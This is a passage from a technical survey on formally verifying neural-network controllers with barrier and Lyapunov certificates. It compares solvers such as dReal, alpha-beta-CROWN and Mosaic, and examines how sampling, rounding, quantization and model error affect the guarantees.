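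The cart-pole check is harder in one respect because the input is not fixed. To verify a control barrier function, the program has to show that at each state some force between −10 and 10 newtons keeps the system safe. The guarantee is more limited, though, because the safety requirement restricts only the cart's position, while the region of interest also limits the cart's speed to 3 metres per second and the pole's angle to 30 degrees. The check does not rule out trajectories that leave the region by exceeding the speed or angle limit. Unless the certified set stays clear of those limits, the proof covers the cart only while it remains inside the region.

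Wang's master's thesis at Delft, *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had already applied linear bounds to neural control barrier functions. It combined the bounds with repeated splitting and drew new training data from the regions that the verifier could not prove safe.

### A neural controller in alpha-beta-CROWN

alpha-beta-CROWN handles a neural controller, a neural certificate or both, because it accepts any formula built from a list of supported operations. The list includes tanh, ReLU, sine, exponentials, multiplication and division. For a closed loop, the user writes a short program that takes the state x, computes the input u from the controller and the velocity from the plant equation, and evaluates B and its gradient. The tool adds the gradient calculation to the formula, so that it can bound the gradient like any other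 quantity.

The verifier searches boxes, whereas the decrease condition concerns the curved surface B = 0. Li and colleagues therefore use a condition that applies throughout a box containing the whole region B ≤ 0. With the sign convention used here, every state x in the box must satisfy

B(x) > 0 or ∇B(x)·f(x) + αB(x) ≤ 0,

where α is a positive constant. Inside the set, where B is negative, this allows B to rise, but only at a rate of at most α times its distance from zero. That distance then shrinks no faster than e^(−αt), so a trajectory that starts where B < 0 never reaches B = 0. This also makes the non-strict inequality safe, provided that B is strictly negative on the initial set.

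With the extra term αB, the user does not have to exclude a ball around the equilibrium, where the Lie derivative is zero. For the one-neuron system with B(x) = x² − 1 and α = 1, the expression on the right is largest at the equilibrium x = 0, where αB makes it −1, leaving a margin of 1. A larger α makes the condition easier to satisfy inside the set and leaves it unchanged on the surface.

The verifier drops a box from the search as soon as either alternative holds throughout the box. The initial and unsafe sets need separate checks, as they do with dReal.

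The tool normally first tries to refute the condition. It picks many states at random and moves them in directions that reduce the margin, which often finds a violation quickly. If that fails, it computes the bounds once for the whole box and then starts splitting the box. It returns "verified", "falsified" with a violating state, or "unknown" if time runs out. Users can run existing dReal scripts by changing the line that imports the solver, so they can easily try both tools on the same query.

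The tool supports large networks, but it is unclear how large a controller it can handle in a closed-loop barrier proof. The most demanding plant for which Li and colleagues mention a verification result is a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, with six state variables. They trained one model by including the verifier's bounds in the loss and another by adding counterexamples to the training data. The first was five times faster to verify, but they do not report the controller's size or the running times.

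The linear bounds are valid for exact arithmetic, but a graphics processor rounds every operation, so the computed bounds can be slightly wrong. dReal's interval method allows for this by rounding its bounds outwards. Li, Vertovec and their colleagues describe no such step in their methods. A margin far larger than the rounding error is a sensible precaution, but a user who needs a strict proof should recompute the final bounds with outward rounding.

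### ReLU certificates, one linear region at a time

If the certificate B is a ReLU network, it divides the state space into regions and equals a linear function wᵀx + b on each one. The surface B = 0 is therefore made of flat pieces, and the gradient of B is a constant w on each piece. In principle, the verifier can list all the pieces and check the sign of w·f(x) on each one.

The gradient does not exist at the corners and edges where pieces meet, and for a control barrier function this can hide a failure. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give the example

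x₁' = x₁ + u, x₂' = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, whose surface B = 0 is a diamond. On each flat side, some input u makes B decrease, so a check that ignores the corners passes. At the top corner (0, 1), however, the right side requires u ≤ −5 and the left side requires u ≥ 5. No input satisfies both, and since x₂' = 5 there for every u, the state leaves the diamond.

Zhang and colleagues therefore check the pieces and all their intersections. They first cut the state space into cubes and use linear bounds to keep only those the surface might cross. They then list the possible on-off patterns in each remaining cube, using a linear program to discard patterns that do not reach the surface. Finally, they solve a nonlinear optimisation problem for each piece and each intersection. They compared their running times with dReal's, and some results are below.

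| State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Linear regions on the surface | Region method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 13 | 0.43 s | 0.36 s |
| 2 | 64 | 47 | 2.0 s | over 3 h |
| 2 | 1,024 | 548 | 108 s | over 3 h |
| 2 | 64, 64 | 102 | 32 s | over 3 h |
| 3 | 64 | 1,645 | 21 s | over 6 h |
| 3 | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 11,749 s | over 6 h |

dReal was slightly faster on the smallest network but fell behind quickly. The number of regions grew slowly with width when there were two state variables, because a curve through the plane crosses few of them. With three variables, the same two-layer architecture had 64 times as many regions on the surface and took about 370 times as long. Zhang and colleagues likewise name the number of state variables as the most important factor. Their largest test, a spacecraft with six state variables and linearised motion, had 207,405 regions and took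 almost four hours.

Listing the regions took nearly all of this time. For the two-layer network with three state variables, checking the conditions took 18 of the 11,749 seconds. *SEEV* (2024) instead starts from an initial set of regions and finds the rest with a breadth-first search. It then checks the flat pieces before the places where they meet, and reports which kind of condition a counterexample violates so that training can correct the violation.

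When the controller is already trained, a verifier doesn't need to check intersections of pieces separately. The controller fixes the control input at each corner, so the system has only one velocity there, and that velocity must satisfy the condition of every adjoining piece. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking each flat piece, including its edges, is necessary and sufficient. If ten pieces meet at a point, the verifier checks at most ten conditions there instead of up to 1,023 combinations.

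To find the first region, Ren and colleagues pick one state where B is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halve the line between them until it is very short. The program then moves to neighbouring regions through shared faces, which reaches every region if the surface is connected. If the surface has several separate parts, proving one of them is enough, provided it encloses the initial set and excludes the unsafe set.

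The check on each piece depends on the plant:

- For a linear plant, a linear program gives the exact answer.
- For a polynomial plant, an exact solver such as Z3 can decide each query.
- For other plants, dReal can prove the condition, but "delta-sat" leaves it undecided.

For a nonlinear plant, the program runs an ordinary optimiser before calling dReal. If the optimiser finds a state that violates the condition, the certificate is wrong, even if a worse violation exists elsewhere.

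Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on plants with two to six state variables, proving 17 valid and refuting seven. For comparison, they ran their own implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method, which gave five proofs, all for a plant with two state variables. In the other cases, it reached no conclusion or ran out of memory. The new method was still slow in higher dimensions. On the six-variable plant, a certificate with one layer of 20 neurons took five and a half hours, while one with two layers of eight neurons each took six minutes. The running time depends on how many regions the surface crosses, so the number of neurons predicts it poorly.

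### Lyapunov networks and Hyperlyve

Wayment and colleagues built Hyperlyve for Lyapunov functions with a single hidden ReLU layer and compared it with alpha-beta-CROWN. Their most informative tests use a pair of coupled oscillators with four state variables and a two-hour time limit.

| Neurons | Linear regions | Hyperlyve | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14,474 | refuted, 390 s | timeout |
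| 80 | 1,021,050 | refuted, 1,426 s | 1,458 s |
| 80 | 876,655 | passed, 1,519 s | timeout |

On the 50-neuron network, alpha-beta-CROWN proved that the function is positive and that it decreases in seven of the eight parts of the region. In the eighth part, it examined 136 million boxes before time ran out. Hyperlyve found three violating states. On the 80-neuron network that passed, alpha-beta-CROWN did not prove or refute anything.

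The refutations are stronger results than the pass, because anyone can check them by evaluating the violating states, while Hyperlyve's sampling-based optimiser could miss a violation. alpha-beta-CROWN's bounds do not have this weakness, so the two tools were not completing the same task when Hyperlyve reported success.

Systems with more state variables were not always harder to verify. For a ten-variable system in which each variable follows x' = −x³, alpha-beta-CROWN verified a 20-neuron function in 740 seconds and Hyperlyve in 115 seconds. The function has only 1,024 regions, the same number as the sum of the variables' absolute values, whose Lie derivative is a sum of separate terms, one per variable. The four-variable oscillators are harder because their equations couple the variables and the trained networks have many more regions. None of these systems includes a neural controller,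 and Wayment and colleagues leave such systems to future work.

### Choosing a verifier

The tools differ in what their answers guarantee as well as in speed.

| Method | Networks it suits | Meaning of a successful check | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, cvc5 | small ReLU or polynomial networks with polynomial plants | the condition holds exactly | a definite violation, or a timeout |
| dReal | small or shallow networks, including tanh | the condition holds exactly | a violation within δ, or a timeout |
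| Linear bounds, including alpha-beta-CROWN | larger networks with most common activations | the condition holds, apart from rounding errors | a definite violation, or "unknown" |
| Ren and colleagues | ReLU certificates | the condition holds exactly, subject to the solver's arithmetic | a definite violation, or undecided for some nonlinear plants |
| Zhang and colleagues | ReLU control barrier functions | the condition holds if the optimiser found every true minimum | no reliable conclusion, according to Ren and colleagues |
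| Hyperlyve | one-layer ReLU Lyapunov functions | the optimiser found no violation | a set of violating states |

Zhang and colleagues' conditions are exact, but a nonlinear optimiser used to check them may stop at a local minimum, in which case its answer is not a proof. Linear bounds are sound but not exact. They can prove a condition, but a failure to prove it may only mean that the bounds were too loose. If the margin is zero, splitting may continue forever, whereas a delta-complete solver must eventually stop with "delta-sat".

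dReal is a good first choice when the controller is a tanh network with one hidden layer, the certificate is quadratic and the system has two or three state variables. Tuncali and colleagues' steering controller with 1,000 neurons is an example. If dReal times out and loose bounds seem to be the cause, alpha-beta-CROWN is the natural next tool. It is also the better starting point for a deep controller or a tanh certificate with several layers. Its search for violations is useful even when another solver will do the final proof, because it often refutes a wrong candidate within seconds.

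The method of Ren and colleagues can give a definite answer for a ReLU network certificate when linear bounds are inconclusive. It is practical when the surface crosses thousands of regions, but less so with hundreds of thousands. A ReLU controller with a quadratic certificate could use the same idea, with one query for each linear region of the controller.

The published speed comparisons should count for less than a trial on the user's own problem. Vertovec, Zhang, Ren, Wayment and their colleagues each ran the tests in which their own method came out ahead, and chose the plants and networks. For example, Zhang and colleagues' method verified most of the networks in their own tests but only five of 24 in those of Ren and colleagues.

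None of these tests gives good reason to expect one query to verify the whole closed loop when the plant is coupled and nonlinear and has more than about six state variables. For such a plant, simplifying the certificate or dividing the proof into parts, as the VerSAILLE method and its verifier Mosaic do, is more promising than switching solvers again.

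## Dividing the safety proof into smaller checks

Faster verifiers check each box more quickly, but the number of boxes still grows steeply with the number of state variables. For a large plant, it can be better to split the proof than to check the whole closed loop in one query. If someone has already proved which actions are safe for the plant, the solver only has to check that the network chooses one of them. The proof can also use several simple certificates, each covering part of a region or part of a plant. For some plants, checking a few well-chosen states is enough to prove safety for all the others.

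### Proving which actions are safe

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduce VerSAILLE, a method that separates the plant from the network. Their running example is adaptive cruise control, in which one car follows another that drives at constant speed. The gap between the cars is p, and v is its rate of change, which is negative while the gap is closing. The controller picks the relative acceleration a at least once every T seconds. The equations are p' = v and v' = a, and a equals b under full braking.

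Full braking takes |v|/b seconds to stop the gap from closing, which uses up v²/(2b) of the gap. The car can therefore avoid a collision from any state with p > v²/(2b). (The paper's appendix has "≥", which would let the bumpers touch.)

A *control envelope* is a set of permitted actions for each state. Here, full braking is always permitted. Any other a is permitted if the same inequality would still hold T seconds later:

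p + vT + aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2b).

If the gap would stop closing within those T seconds, its smallest value, p − v²/(2a), must also be positive. The paper's experiments use b = 100 and T = 0.1. With a gap of 10 and v = −40, full braking takes 8 units to stop. Coasting for 0.1 seconds would leave only 6, less than the 8 needed to stop, so the controller must choose an a above 46.9.

The proof that this envelope prevents collisions uses *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for programs that combine discrete decisions with differential equations. The program picks any permitted action, lets the plant run for up to T seconds, and repeats these steps any number of times. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks that p stays positive throughout. The proof does not involve the network, so it remains valid when engineers retrain the controller.

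A delta-complete solver such as dReal could not prove this part by checking v² − 2bp as a barrier certificate. This function's Lie derivative is 2v(a − b), which is exactly zero under full braking and so leaves dReal no margin. A symbolic proof can handle an exact zero.

The next step is to turn the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the new action. The solver searches the safe set for a state at which the network's output violates this formula. If no such state exists, the network's action is always permitted, and by induction the closed loop stays safe indefinitely. This query contains the network but no differential equation or Lie derivative.

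### Checking the network with Mosaic

Verifiers for ReLU networks usually accept only linear limits on inputs and outputs, but the envelope's limits are polynomial. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which works in four steps.

1. **Enclose.** Add linear limits on either side of each polynomial limit, and keep the original as well.
2. **Divide.** Cut the network's input space into pieces that do not overlap, with one linear query for each piece.
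3. **Search.** Use an existing ReLU verifier to list every region of inputs where the output might break a limit. Within each region, the network is a single linear function.
4. **Filter.** Substitute that linear function into the original polynomial limits, and ask Z3 whether the region contains a real violation.

The query in the last step has at most one variable per network input, however many neurons the network has. Because this step removes false alarms, Mosaic's answer is exact for ReLU networks. The second step greatly reduces the number of cases to check. For one aircraft controller, listing the combinations of linear constraints separately could produce up to 39 trillion cases, while Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

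For a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons, Mosaic took 87 seconds to find that about 3% of the inputs led to unsafe actions. Simulations confirmed that some of these cases ended in crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network, starting more of the training runs in the unsafe regions. Mosaic then proved it safe in 124 seconds, except at gaps below 0.08, where a backup controller would have to brake. dReal did not finish either query within 12 hours. The plant has only two state variables, so the difficulty probably comes from the size and depth of the network.

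The guarantee has no time limit, but it assumes the front car's speed is constant. It also covers only gaps up to 100, because the model discards any run that leaves the chosen ranges. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same logic to highway driving, where the surrounding cars change speed.

The hardest test was a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has six layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from an earlier published proof and considered only intruders in level flight. Of the eight networks they checked, the two that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. Each proof took about 20 minutes. The proof for "do not climb" needed the filter step because the linear limits alone gave false alarms.

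The other six networks were unsafe, and listing all the unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one case, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The two proofs do not make the whole system safe, because a verified network can issue an advisory that switches the system to an unsafe one.

### When a safe network fails the check

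A person has to supply the envelope, the safe set and most of the ideas in the proof, although tools can automate parts of this work. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug dosing, had no existing envelope to reuse and built its proof from the differential equations for the drug.

The check can reject a network that would never cause an accident. Suppose a car always starts 50 units behind the one in front, at the same speed, and its controller maintains that gap. The controller might accelerate wrongly at a gap of 1 unit, but the car never gets that close. The query still covers this state because it lies in the safe set. Removing the state from the set would require proving that the car never reaches it, which is the original closed-loop problem. An overly strict envelope can also reject safe behaviour.

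dReal could still be useful for small tanh controllers. VerSAILLE's theorem covers them, but Mosaic does not, since it needs the network to be piecewise linear. dReal could also replace Z3 in the filter step if the limits contained sines or exponentials.

### A chain of certificates

A large region may be too hard for one certificate even when the plant is small. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, studied a spacecraft that docks with another. Its state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, and the controller acts at discrete time steps. Each certificate is a function V with constants α > β and ε > 0 such that

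- V ≤ β at every initial state,
- V ≥ α at every unsafe state,
- V falls by at least ε in one step from every state outside the goal where V ≤ β.

V is bounded below, so it can't fall forever. The spacecraft must therefore reach the goal, and it never passes through an unsafe state on the way.

Mandal and colleagues build a chain of these certificates outwards from the docking area. Each outer stage's goal is the certified region, V ≤ β, of the next stage inwards, so the spacecraft reaches a state where that inner stage's guarantee holds. The outermost stage must cover all the true initial states and avoid all the true unsafe ones.

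Each stage has its own controller, and a simple program switches between them. The argument would also work with a single controller for all stages, as long as every certificate is valid for it.

The controllers have two layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and the certificates have two layers of 30. With a limit of 12 hours, training and verifying a single certificate succeeded in two of five runs when the spacecraft started within 3 metres of the target along each axis, and in none for 4 or 5 metres. A chain of five certificates covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis and took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest run for each stage. The chain enlarged the starting region, but the plant stayed the same size, with four state variables in every query.

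The intermediate regions have to be chosen by hand, and adding more of them can increase the total time. To reach 6 metres, a chain with intermediate regions of 3, 4 and 5 metres took 2.7 hours. Adding another at 2 metres raised this to 5.2 hours.

A chain can fail for a controller that is safe overall. Each inner stage treats additional states as unsafe, usually everything more than a metre outside its starting region. A spacecraft that swings wide before it docks would enter those states, even if it stays far from any real danger. The spiral paths in Mandal and colleagues' simulations suggest this could happen in practice.

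The same conditions would suit dReal if the networks used tanh or the plant were nonlinear. Each stage's decrease condition already excludes its goal, which contains the equilibrium. If the user defines a handover region separately, there should be a gap between its boundary and the boundary of the next certified region.

### One certificate per subsystem

When a plant consists of many connected parts, each part can have its own certificate. Suppose a ring contains many copies of the one-neuron system, and each is pushed by its two neighbours:

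xᵢ' = xᵢ − 2 tanh(xᵢ) + 0.2xᵢ₋₁ + 0.2xᵢ₊₁.

A system that starts in the interval |x| ≤ 1 stays there under any disturbance below 0.52. While both its neighbours are in the same interval, they disturb it by at most 0.4 in total, so no system can be the first to leave. One query with three state variables therefore proves the ring safe, however many systems it contains.

In general, let Bᵢ be the barrier function of subsystem i. The condition where the pieces meet is that Bᵢ decreases at every state where Bᵢ = 0 and all the neighbours' barrier functions are at most 0. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use a related condition. With the sign convention used here, it is

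Bᵢ' ≤ mᵢ₁B₁ + mᵢ₂B₂ + … + mᵢqB_q,

where q is the number of subsystems and the weight mᵢⱼ can't be negative unless i = j. When Bᵢ = 0 and the other functions are at most 0, the right-hand side can't be positive. With a negative weight, a neighbour deep inside its own safe set would make the right-hand side positive and allow Bᵢ to rise through zero.

Zhou and colleagues trained controllers and certificates for a line of vehicles, with one set of queries per vehicle. This took 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six, and timed out for 30. They then reused the three-vehicle results for lines of 30 and 300 vehicles, with no further training or checking.

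Their theorem does not justify this reuse because it requires each vehicle in the new line to correspond to a different vehicle in the verified one. The new line therefore can't be longer. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) has the same restriction in its proof. The ring example suggests a repair for safety claims. If every vehicle has the same equations and controller, and its condition involves only a fixed number of neighbours, one verified condition applies to all of them. The vehicles at the two ends would need their own checks.

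A delta-complete solver could also remove some approximations from this method. Zhou and colleagues' verifier needs discrete time and a neural network in place of the plant's equations, so they add an allowance for the resulting errors. They estimate the network's error from its largest value on a grid, but the error could be larger between grid points. dReal can work with the original equations in continuous time, and each query has few enough variables to make this realistic. Someone still has to decide where to divide the plant and what each part may assume about its neighbours.

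The cut can also destroy the proof. Take two one-neuron systems that push each other in opposite senses:

x₁' = x₁ − 2 tanh(x₁) + 0.9x₂, x₂' = x₂ − 2 tanh(x₂) − 0.9x₁.

Both systems start within 0.5 of zero and are unsafe from 2 onwards. The function x₁² + x₂² − 1 is a barrier certificate for the pair, because the systems' pushes on each other cancel in its Lie derivative, which is at most −1.05 on the boundary. But separate intervals |x₁| ≤ c and |x₂| ≤ c fail for every c of at least 0.5, because each is checked against the worst push from the other system, which leaves out the cancellation. At c = 0.5, each system moves inwards at a speed of 0.42 on its own, but the other can push it outwards at 0.45.

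Adding the local functions can preserve such cancellations. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) proves that the sum is a barrier certificate if a matrix built from the local conditions and the connections passes one further test. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) combines local certificates with a *small-gain* argument, which requires that influences weaken as they pass around a loop of subsystems.

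### Plants that preserve order

A discrete-time system is *monotone* if raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. For example, let each of n variables follow

xᵢ(next) = 0.5xᵢ + 0.4 tanh(xᵢ₋₁),

where the first variable depends on the last. If every variable equals 1, every next value is 0.80. Any state whose variables are all at most 1 must therefore also stay at or below 1. A single evaluation proves this for a thousand variables as easily as for two.

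In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) develop this idea for *upper-closed* unsafe sets, in which raising any variable of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. Traffic density above a limit is an example. They prove that a monotone system with an unsafe set of this kind is safe exactly when it has a barrier function B that never falls as any variable rises. If the system is safe, such a function can be built from the set of all states that lie at or below some reachable state. Monotonicity keeps the system inside this set, and the set contains no unsafe state, because the reachable state above it would then be unsafe too.

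This reduces the check on a rectangular cell to its lowest and highest corners. Suppose the certified set is where B ≤ δ, with δ now a chosen level rather than a solver's tolerance. If B ≤ δ at the lowest corner, the check requires B ≤ δ one step after the highest corner. Every state in between then satisfies the condition. The other two conditions need checking only at the highest corners of the cells that cover the initial set and the lowest corners of those that cover the unsafe set, respectively.

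The largest system that Alavi and colleagues certified is a network of 13,659 oscillators, connected like a European power grid. This took 787 seconds and 13,666 simulator evaluations. They trained a monotone controller together with the certificate instead of verifying an existing controller, and every oscillator had its own control input.

The number of evaluations grows only linearly with the number of variables if the number of cells stays the same, but the number of cells may also grow. A traffic example with two variables failed the corner check with four cells and needed 103,000 cells to pass. The check can therefore fail for a safe system because the cells are too coarse. For 1,000 traffic variables, Alavi and colleagues instead used a condition that spans 50,000 time steps.

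Most closed loops with a feedback controller are not monotone. In the steering example, a larger angle error increases the distance error, but a larger distance error makes the controller reduce the angle error. Reversing the sign of one variable does not help, because it reverses both effects, so one of them still breaks the order. The car's unsafe set is not upper-closed either, since the car can leave the road on either side.

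The user has to know that the plant is monotone, since finitely many simulator runs can't prove it. If the equations are available, dReal could search for a state where raising one variable lowers the next value of another. These queries are small when each equation involves only a few variables, but a controller that uses every measurement would bring all the variables back into the queries.

Alavi and colleagues argue that monotonicity is only a mild restriction because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. A common construction doubles the number of variables by tracking a lower and an upper bound for each. If the larger system is safe, so is the original, but the original can be safe even when the larger system is not. For the two systems that push each other with strength 0.9, bounds that start at ±0.5 move outwards until they reach the unsafe states at ±2, although the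 real trajectories never leave the unit circle.

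## What a successful check says about the deployed system

If all three barrier queries return "unsat", the closed loop written in the formula is safe. In that model, the controller updates its command continuously and computes with real numbers, and the plant follows its equations exactly, none of which is true of a real machine. The result also relies on a correct solver and a correct translation of the network into a formula. Many of the differences between the model and the machine act like a disturbance, so the proof often carries over to the machine if its margin is large enough.

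### Holding each command for a period

A computer measures the state, calculates a command, and holds that command until the next measurement. Suppose the one-neuron controller measures x₀ and holds u = −2 tanh(x₀). With a = 2 tanh(x₀), the plant follows x' = x − a until the next update, so

x(t) = a − (a − x₀)eᵗ.

For x₀ between 0 and 1, a is larger than x₀ and the state falls. It passes zero and keeps falling, because the held command still pushes it down. It reaches −1 at the time

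T = ln((1 + 2 tanh x₀) / (2 tanh x₀ − x₀)).

This time is 1.51 for x₀ = 0.5 and 1.57 for x₀ = 1, with a minimum of about 1.468 near x₀ = 0.68. If the period is shorter than this minimum, every trajectory that starts in the interval |x| ≤ 1 stays inside it, because the state moves in only one direction between updates. If the period is longer, trajectories from around 0.68 leave through −1 and, by symmetry, those from around −0.68 leave through 1.

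The continuous-time proof does not reveal this failure, because its decrease condition covers only x = ±1, where the state moves inwards at a speed of 0.52, and the failure begins at an interior state. A large margin on the boundary also does not guarantee a large tolerance for held commands. The interval |x| ≤ 1.9 has a velocity margin of only 0.012 but stays invariant for periods up to about 1.81. The system is therefore still safe with a period of 1.6, although the certificate with c = 1 no longer proves it.

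Most plants have no such simple solution, so engineers use sufficient conditions. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) add an allowance to the decrease condition at each measured state. One version is l₁TΔ, where T is the period, Δ is the plant's greatest speed and l₁ bounds how quickly the terms of the condition change with the state. With this version, the candidate x² − 1 passes for periods up to about 0.045. Another version bounds the second derivative of B between updates. Its allowance is at most half as large, and the candidate passes for periods up to about 0.12.

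Both limits are far below 1.47 because the conditions allow for any permitted command and the worst state in the set. A verifier checking a fixed network can use the specific command the network will hold, so it can often prove a higher limit. The difference between the two versions still matters in practice. In simulations of an obstacle-avoiding vehicle and a rotating spacecraft, Breeden and colleagues used their conditions to complete tasks that failed under earlier ones.

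Other repairs change the set or the proof:

- *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a slightly larger set stays invariant if the error from holding commands is small enough. The larger set must still exclude the unsafe states.
- *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) checks the state at the next update and adds a margin for the motion in between. The required margin grows in proportion to the period.
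- A proof in differential dynamic logic can include the period from the start, as the cruise-control proof and *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* do.
- alpha-beta-CROWN can check a discrete-time closed loop directly, as Li and colleagues show. Someone then has to bound the plant's motion between the discrete steps.

Delay adds to the problem because a command that takes time τ to reach the actuator and then stays in force for T can be based on a measurement as old as T + τ. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) adjusts the invariant set for held commands. The engineer also needs an upper bound on T, because the longest gap between updates in a test log may not be the longest possible. A watchdog timer can switch to a backup controller when an update is late.

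When the controller runs faster, methods that follow the loop one update at a time need more steps to cover the same duration, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that they eventually fail as the frequency rises. The paper instead verifies the continuously updated version of a system that earlier work had analysed at one update per second. A proof for either version does not automatically cover the other.

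Faster updates can even be unsafe. The antibiotic controller in *Vancomycert* gives a dose every 12 hours, and its proof assumes that each dose reaches its peak in the blood before the next is given. An early dose would violate that assumption.

### Rounding, quantization and different versions of tanh

Tuncali and colleagues assume that the deployed steering controller uses the same weights and functions as the dReal queries. They warn that dReal and MATLAB, which ran their simulations, may treat the exponential function and the network's constants slightly differently.

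Two correct formulas for tanh can give different results on a computer because of rounding. In exact arithmetic, tanh(v) equals 2/(1 + e^(−2v)) − 1. For v = 10⁻⁸, a single-precision program that uses this formula returns 0, because e^(−2v) rounds to 1. A more careful tanh routine returns 10⁻⁸. A difference this small rarely matters for a controller, but researchers have used rounding to find counterexamples to properties proved about image classifiers.

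In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to give exact answers. They adjusted an image's brightness until its classification only just passed MIPVerify's robustness check. They then found a nearby image that the deployed network classified differently, which MIPVerify's result should have ruled out. Routines within the same software library rounded differently, so they had to attack each one separately. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later reported such failures for unaltered test images.

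Rounding the verifier's own bounds outwards keeps its proof valid for the real-valued network, but the proof may not hold for the deployed network, whose floating-point result can depend on the order in which it adds terms. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour on particular hardware or software. All the verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour.

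The effect is much smaller in networks that nobody has tampered with. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports counterexamples to a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. For three normally trained networks in single precision, the counterexamples changed the images by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the usual, much larger robustness limits found none. Murray then added a bias of one million to each neuron in a network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. Accuracy barely changed, but 24 of the 9,549 certified test images now had counterexamples at the usual limit.

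A controller with a continuous output is less sensitive to small errors than a classifier. Near a decision boundary, a tiny error can change a classifier's answer completely, whereas a tiny error in a steering command changes the steering only slightly. If the deployed command differs from the command in the formula by at most e, the proof can treat the difference as a bounded disturbance.

In single precision, adding 1,000 terms can cause a rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁵ times the sum of their absolute values, or 0.006 if that sum is 100. Tuncali and colleagues' query proves that their function W decreases at a rate of more than 10⁻⁶, which is too small to guarantee that W still decreases with an error of that size. The true margin is probably much larger, but the engineer would have to rerun the query with a larger required rate to prove it.

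Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, causes larger errors. Suppose an actuator accepts commands between −2 and 2 in 256 equally spaced levels (8 bits). Rounding to the nearest level changes the command by at most 0.008, which is within the 0.012 margin of the one-neuron certificate with c = 1.9. With 7 bits the error can reach 0.016, which exceeds that margin. The certificate with c = 1 has enough margin for either error. Quantizing the weights as well would need a separate bound.

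In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) apply such a bound to the deployed code. They include the permitted error in the safety condition, verify the network against that condition, and use the tool Daisy to generate fixed-point code whose error stays within the bound. For a cruise-control network with 256 ReLU neurons, the permitted error in acceleration was 1.0. Verification took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when no error was permitted, and generating the code took about an hour and a half.

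Teuber and colleagues first had to repair the cruise-control envelope from VerSAILLE. That envelope relies on exact full braking, so slightly weaker braking from the edge of the safe set would cause a collision. The original proof is correct, but no controller with imprecise braking can meet its assumptions. The researchers also studied a controller that chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating. A tiny error can make it switch actions, as with a classifier, so the proof has to show that both actions are safe wherever a switch is possible.

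For a tanh network, the engineer also needs an error bound for the tanh routine on the target device. Murray's theory excludes tanh because computing it involves rounding. Comparing the deployed code with a high-precision evaluation at many states will catch the wrong weights or a missing scaling step, but it does not prove a bound.

### Errors in the plant model and the measurements

Suppose the real plant follows x' = f(x) + d, where the disturbance d can vary with time but never exceeds D in size. The disturbance changes the Lie derivative by ∇B·d, which is at most |∇B|D. The decrease condition therefore becomes

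∇B(x)·f(x) + |∇B(x)|D < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The extra term reduces the margin but adds no variables to the query. For B = x² − c², the term is 2cD.

The next table gives the largest error of each kind that the one-neuron certificates tolerate when there is no other error.

| Error | Closed loop with the error | c = 1 | c = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside push or wrong command | x' = x − 2 tanh(x) + d | 0.52 | 0.012 |
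| Wrong growth rate in the plant | x' = (1 + e)x − 2 tanh(x) | 52% | 0.66% |
| Sensor error | x' = x − 2 tanh(x + n) | 0.45 | 0.068 |

At c = 1.9, the system tolerates a larger error in the measurement than in the command. The neuron is nearly saturated there, so a wrong measurement hardly changes its output.

Proving that the system tolerates each error alone does not show that it tolerates them together, because they all reduce the same margin. At c = 1, a sensor error of 0.1 reduces the inward speed from 0.52 to 0.43, and a 10% error in the growth rate reduces it further to 0.33, which is all that remains to absorb rounding errors and outside disturbances.

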